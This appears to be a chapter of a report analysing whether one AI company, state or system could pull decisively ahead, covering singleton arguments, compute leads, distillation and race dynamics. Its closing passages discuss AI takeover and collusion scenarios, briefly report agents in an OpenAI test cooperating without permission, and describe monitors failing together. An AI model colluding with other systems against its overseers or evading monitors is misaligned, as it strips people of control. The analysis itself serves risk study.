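Governments can still overrule the companies that build advanced AI. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), which reports these events, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order had called only for voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

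The withdrawal is good evidence that a state can use its legal authority to control a leading AI company. But it does not show that a state could stop an AI that had copied itself onto other computers, or that it would dare to withdraw one that ran its hospitals and army. Nor does it show that the public has much say. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose how its system for examining models worked.

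A few people can also hold most of the control inside a company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) explains what Anthropic told investors before it sold shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held through their holding company. They keep that vote even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose it only if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

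Public shareholders therefore own part of Anthropic but have almost no control over it. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that people could keep their influence by owning capital, since shares can provide an income without a say in what AI does. It does not show that the founders could use the company's AI to seize power, because they still need employees, customers and computing power, and they have to obey the government, as the company did in June. The voting rules also give little information about who could secretly change a model's training, which would be necessary to give it a secret loyalty.

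## Could one AI system, company or state pull decisively ahead?

Today, governments can overrule AI companies, and rivals can overtake them. Both checks would fail if one developer's AI became so much better than everyone else's that nobody could resist it. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this could happen even if that developer started only a few months ahead.

### From a short lead to a singleton

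*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out the argument that an intelligence explosion would turn a short lead in time into a large lead in ability. On this argument, a large enough lead would give a project a decisive strategic advantage, and a superintelligence with that advantage would probably use it to form a singleton.

The first step depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader better by a factor of:

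2^(L/D)

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The table shows why a lead that hardly matters today could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares the effect to the Tour de France, where riders spread out on a descent because the same gap in seconds becomes a longer gap in metres. However, capability is not really a single quantity, and nobody knows what an AI 64 times as capable could do in a war.

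Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including atomic bombs and satellites. The leader's head start ranged from one month to five years. If an intelligence explosion took days, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

In between, one project might or might not pull decisively ahead. Suppose it takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. Progress is slow for the first nine months because people still do most of the research, and fast for the last three because the AI does it. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival gets to the fast part. But Grace points out that most of the improvement during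 the slow part comes from the rest of the world, so everyone else is probably improving quickly too.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine that people hardly noticed. Bostrom thinks one will more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence about whether one AI project will win a race.

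A singleton could prevent arms races and other failures of cooperation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that if such a failure threatens human survival, it may be worth giving someone a decisive advantage to stabilise the world. But a badly run singleton, unlike a badly run country, would have no neighbours that its people could move to or that it could copy.

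### Why might a leader hold back?

*Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives several reasons why an AI able to take over the world might do so when a person in the same position might hold back.

Most people would not stake everything they own on a coin toss to double it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. States are similarly cautious with their territory. But an AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would take the bet at any odds better than even.

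Human conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to keep to the existing rules. A single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem. But Grace notes that copies of an AI may not act as one agent, since different people may own them and use them for different purposes.

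How much harm a takeover would cause also matters. A government that would never kill millions of people to rule the world might be tempted by a technology that could disarm every other country without hurting anyone.

These differences apply fully only if the AI makes the decision. If a government controls the AI, its leaders may still be cautious, divided or unwilling to do harm, although better technology would make domination easier for them too.

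### The American nuclear monopoly

One historical test is the United States' monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted 49 months, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, at times supported threatening the Soviets with a nuclear attack to stop them building their own bomb. John von Neumann also favoured a first strike. In 1946 the US government tried a peaceful alternative, the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and stopped the permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing punishments for violations. Stalin refused because the United States and its allies could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union.

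One explanation for American restraint is that a nuclear attack would have done too much human and moral harm. Another is that it might not have worked. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 7*, one reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and destroyed much of its army and industry. Losing a few more cities might not have defeated it, and American bombers would first have had to get past its air defences.

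If the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had nuclear weapons but chose not to, then leaders do not always use such an advantage. If it could not have, then even a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons was not a decisive advantage. The second explanation is at least as plausible, but it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage from AI. The nuclear monopoly didn't stop Soviet industry, spying or research, while a superintelligence might outdo its rivals in all three.

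The example also concerns a state that already had a large share of the world's wealth. Grace thinks any small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to take over the world the same way.

### How far ahead is far enough?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine". Its best-known supporter, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level AI from vastly superhuman AI. Automated factories might then build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, so even nuclear weapons would no longer protect a rival. Lawfare notes that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on these ideas.

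Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But Cortés needed tens of thousands of local soldiers, so the comparison favours the leader less than it seems to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being first is enough to gain a decisive advantage. An AI that could overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose AI is only one step behind. If AI improves gradually, a decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead, such as having level 30 AI when everyone else has level 15.

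Suppose each extra level multiplies a side's odds of winning a war by 1.5. A side one level ahead then has a 60% chance of victory, and few governments would go to war with a nuclear power at those odds. A side fifteen levels ahead has odds of more than 400 to 1.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why such a long lead would be hard to build. Each improvement may need more computing power than the last, while followers can learn from what the leader has done. Spies can steal a finished model. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would stop a powerful state's most determined efforts. A rival that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

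A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that stealing secrets would become much harder once AI did all the research, because no human employees would know them and a human spy could not get a job in a company made up of AI systems. This is a good answer to spying if the AI systems are loyal. An all-AI workforce would do less to protect data centers from missiles, and the commenter's own forecast assumes that nobody attacks.

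In *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which means doubling its productivity about 13 times.

The leading companies are now much larger. Anthropic has recently been spending about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, so by the same reckoning it would need to become about 250 times as productive, which is eight doublings. That would require a lead of eight months if productivity doubled every month, or eight years if it doubled every year.

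Another reader told Christiano that a project might need to outmatch only the world's armies, or could steal what it did not produce. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to seize a very rich company's assets than the other way round. This is one reason to think a state is more likely than a company to gain a decisive advantage.

### Could one country outgrow the others?

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy grew much faster than other economies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the others, and describes plans for American dominance in AI.

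Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how far this could go. If all countries grow at the same steady percentage, their shares of world output never change. But AI that could do all work might make growth speed up as an economy got bigger, because more output would pay for more AI workers and robots. Forethought illustrates this with the formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

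Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world has 40%. The formula eventually gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, but it still illustrates how output grows before that point.

| Share of the time until the leader's output becomes infinite | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
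|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the others could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought estimates that a shift as large as Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would raise its share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

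The most serious obstacle to one country pulling ahead is that others can copy its technology. Countries such as Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. American AI systems would be most profitable if they could use the factories and workers of other countries. But if they taught a German factory to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. For the US to outgrow everyone else, its government would have to stop American companies from making many such deals.

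Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It considers a single company less likely to outgrow the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result with a model of two competing economies. A lead can grow without an intelligence explosion if using AI widely produces data that improve it, or if the profits pay for more chips, as long as these effects outweigh imitation. For example, if they add 30% to the gap each year and imitation removes 20%, the gap doubles in about seven years. With the percentages reversed, it halves in about the same time.

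Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting early, while the gap is still small. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its owners can control it, so the model leaves out the possibility that the AI itself gains the advantage.

### How close are the leaders now?

No company had a long lead among public models in late 2026. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, took first place on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In November, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* placed Google's newest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

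Amadori and colleagues quote an early Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. It is too soon to say whether outsiders can catch up, but none of the three leaders has left the other two behind.

Models that anyone can download are somewhat further behind. AISI estimated that they trailed the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The length of task that the leading models could complete was then doubling every 4.7 months, so by the formula above they could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the downloadable models could. That is a real advantage, but far smaller than a factor of 64.

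According to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to preserve that lead, but some buyers evade the controls. PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) that the head of Nvidia now believes people are smuggling computers that contain its chips.

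Followers can also use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. An American official quoted in Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Distillation probably does more to help a follower stay close than to help it overtake the leader, because the follower needs a stronger model to learn from. A leader could block distillation by keeping its best model private.

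Public rankings may therefore miss the most important gap, the one between companies' unreleased models. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography within a few months of each other, which suggests that neither company was far ahead.

### What would the losers do?

A state that expects to lose the AI race may act before its rival wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of its own AI.

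War could come partly from uncertainty, because governments can count each other's missiles but can't easily measure each other's AI, so both sides might believe they would win. A government might also attack because it feared that its rival was about to become unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that war would break out. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might alarm a government just as much.

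Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these dangers make racing a bad choice even for the likely winner. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, which they lowered from 2 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. But 1 is still better than 0, so a country that expects its rival to race should race too. They accept that this may be true, but reply that a country can influence its rival's choice through agreements and threats.

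*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states' choice between racing and pausing, and finds that it depends on how much they fear a catastrophe compared with a rival's victory. If they fear a catastrophe enough, a pause can be in each country's own interest.

A group of people may be the most likely to win an early race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that an AI-assisted takeover is easier if people who already have power want it to succeed. Such people could therefore seize control with AI that is too weak to take over on its own, and they would later control the superintelligence as well.

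### Would rival AI systems protect people?

If nobody pulls ahead, the world may contain many very capable AI systems. People would keep much of the power if the systems worked for different human owners who could still switch them off. The outcome is less clear if the systems pursue their own goals.

One hope is that AI systems would keep each other in check. In a 2007 talk quoted below *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested a society of people and AI systems under a shared constitution. People might be too slow to monitor the AI systems, but the systems could monitor each other. Each would have an interest in stopping any other that broke the rules.

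Such a balance might not last. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman notes that people often trade with weaker neighbours because conquest takes a lot of resources and a neighbour's most valuable asset is its people. An AI much stronger than its rivals could conquer them using few resources, then run copies of itself on their computers.

Even a lasting balance of power among AI systems might exclude people. Suppose three AI systems and humanity each control a quarter of the world's resources. If the three systems took humanity's quarter and divided it equally, each would have a third of the total, so they would have a reason to cooperate even if they shared no other goal.

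But two of the three could then take the third system's share and have half each. A system that feared being next would have reason to defend humanity's share, just as human conspirators have reason to keep to the rules. This protection would disappear if AI systems could make binding promises to each other, perhaps by letting each other inspect their programs. People would be at a serious disadvantage if they could neither make such promises nor check them.

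Current AI systems can cooperate against the wishes of the people in charge, but they do not always manage it when each can gain by cheating the others. The agents in OpenAI's July test worked together without permission, though they showed no sign of a plan against humanity. The rival models in the vending-machine simulation kept breaking their agreements to fix prices.

People can make such cooperation harder by using monitors that are unlikely to fail together. If three independent AI monitors each had a 90% chance of reporting a plot, one plot in 1,000 would escape all three. But if there were also a 5% chance that a shared flaw or motive kept all three silent, about one plot in 20 would escape. Adding a different kind of monitor, or a person with the authority and time to investigate, could then help much more than adding a hundred monitors with the same flaw, which would hardly help.
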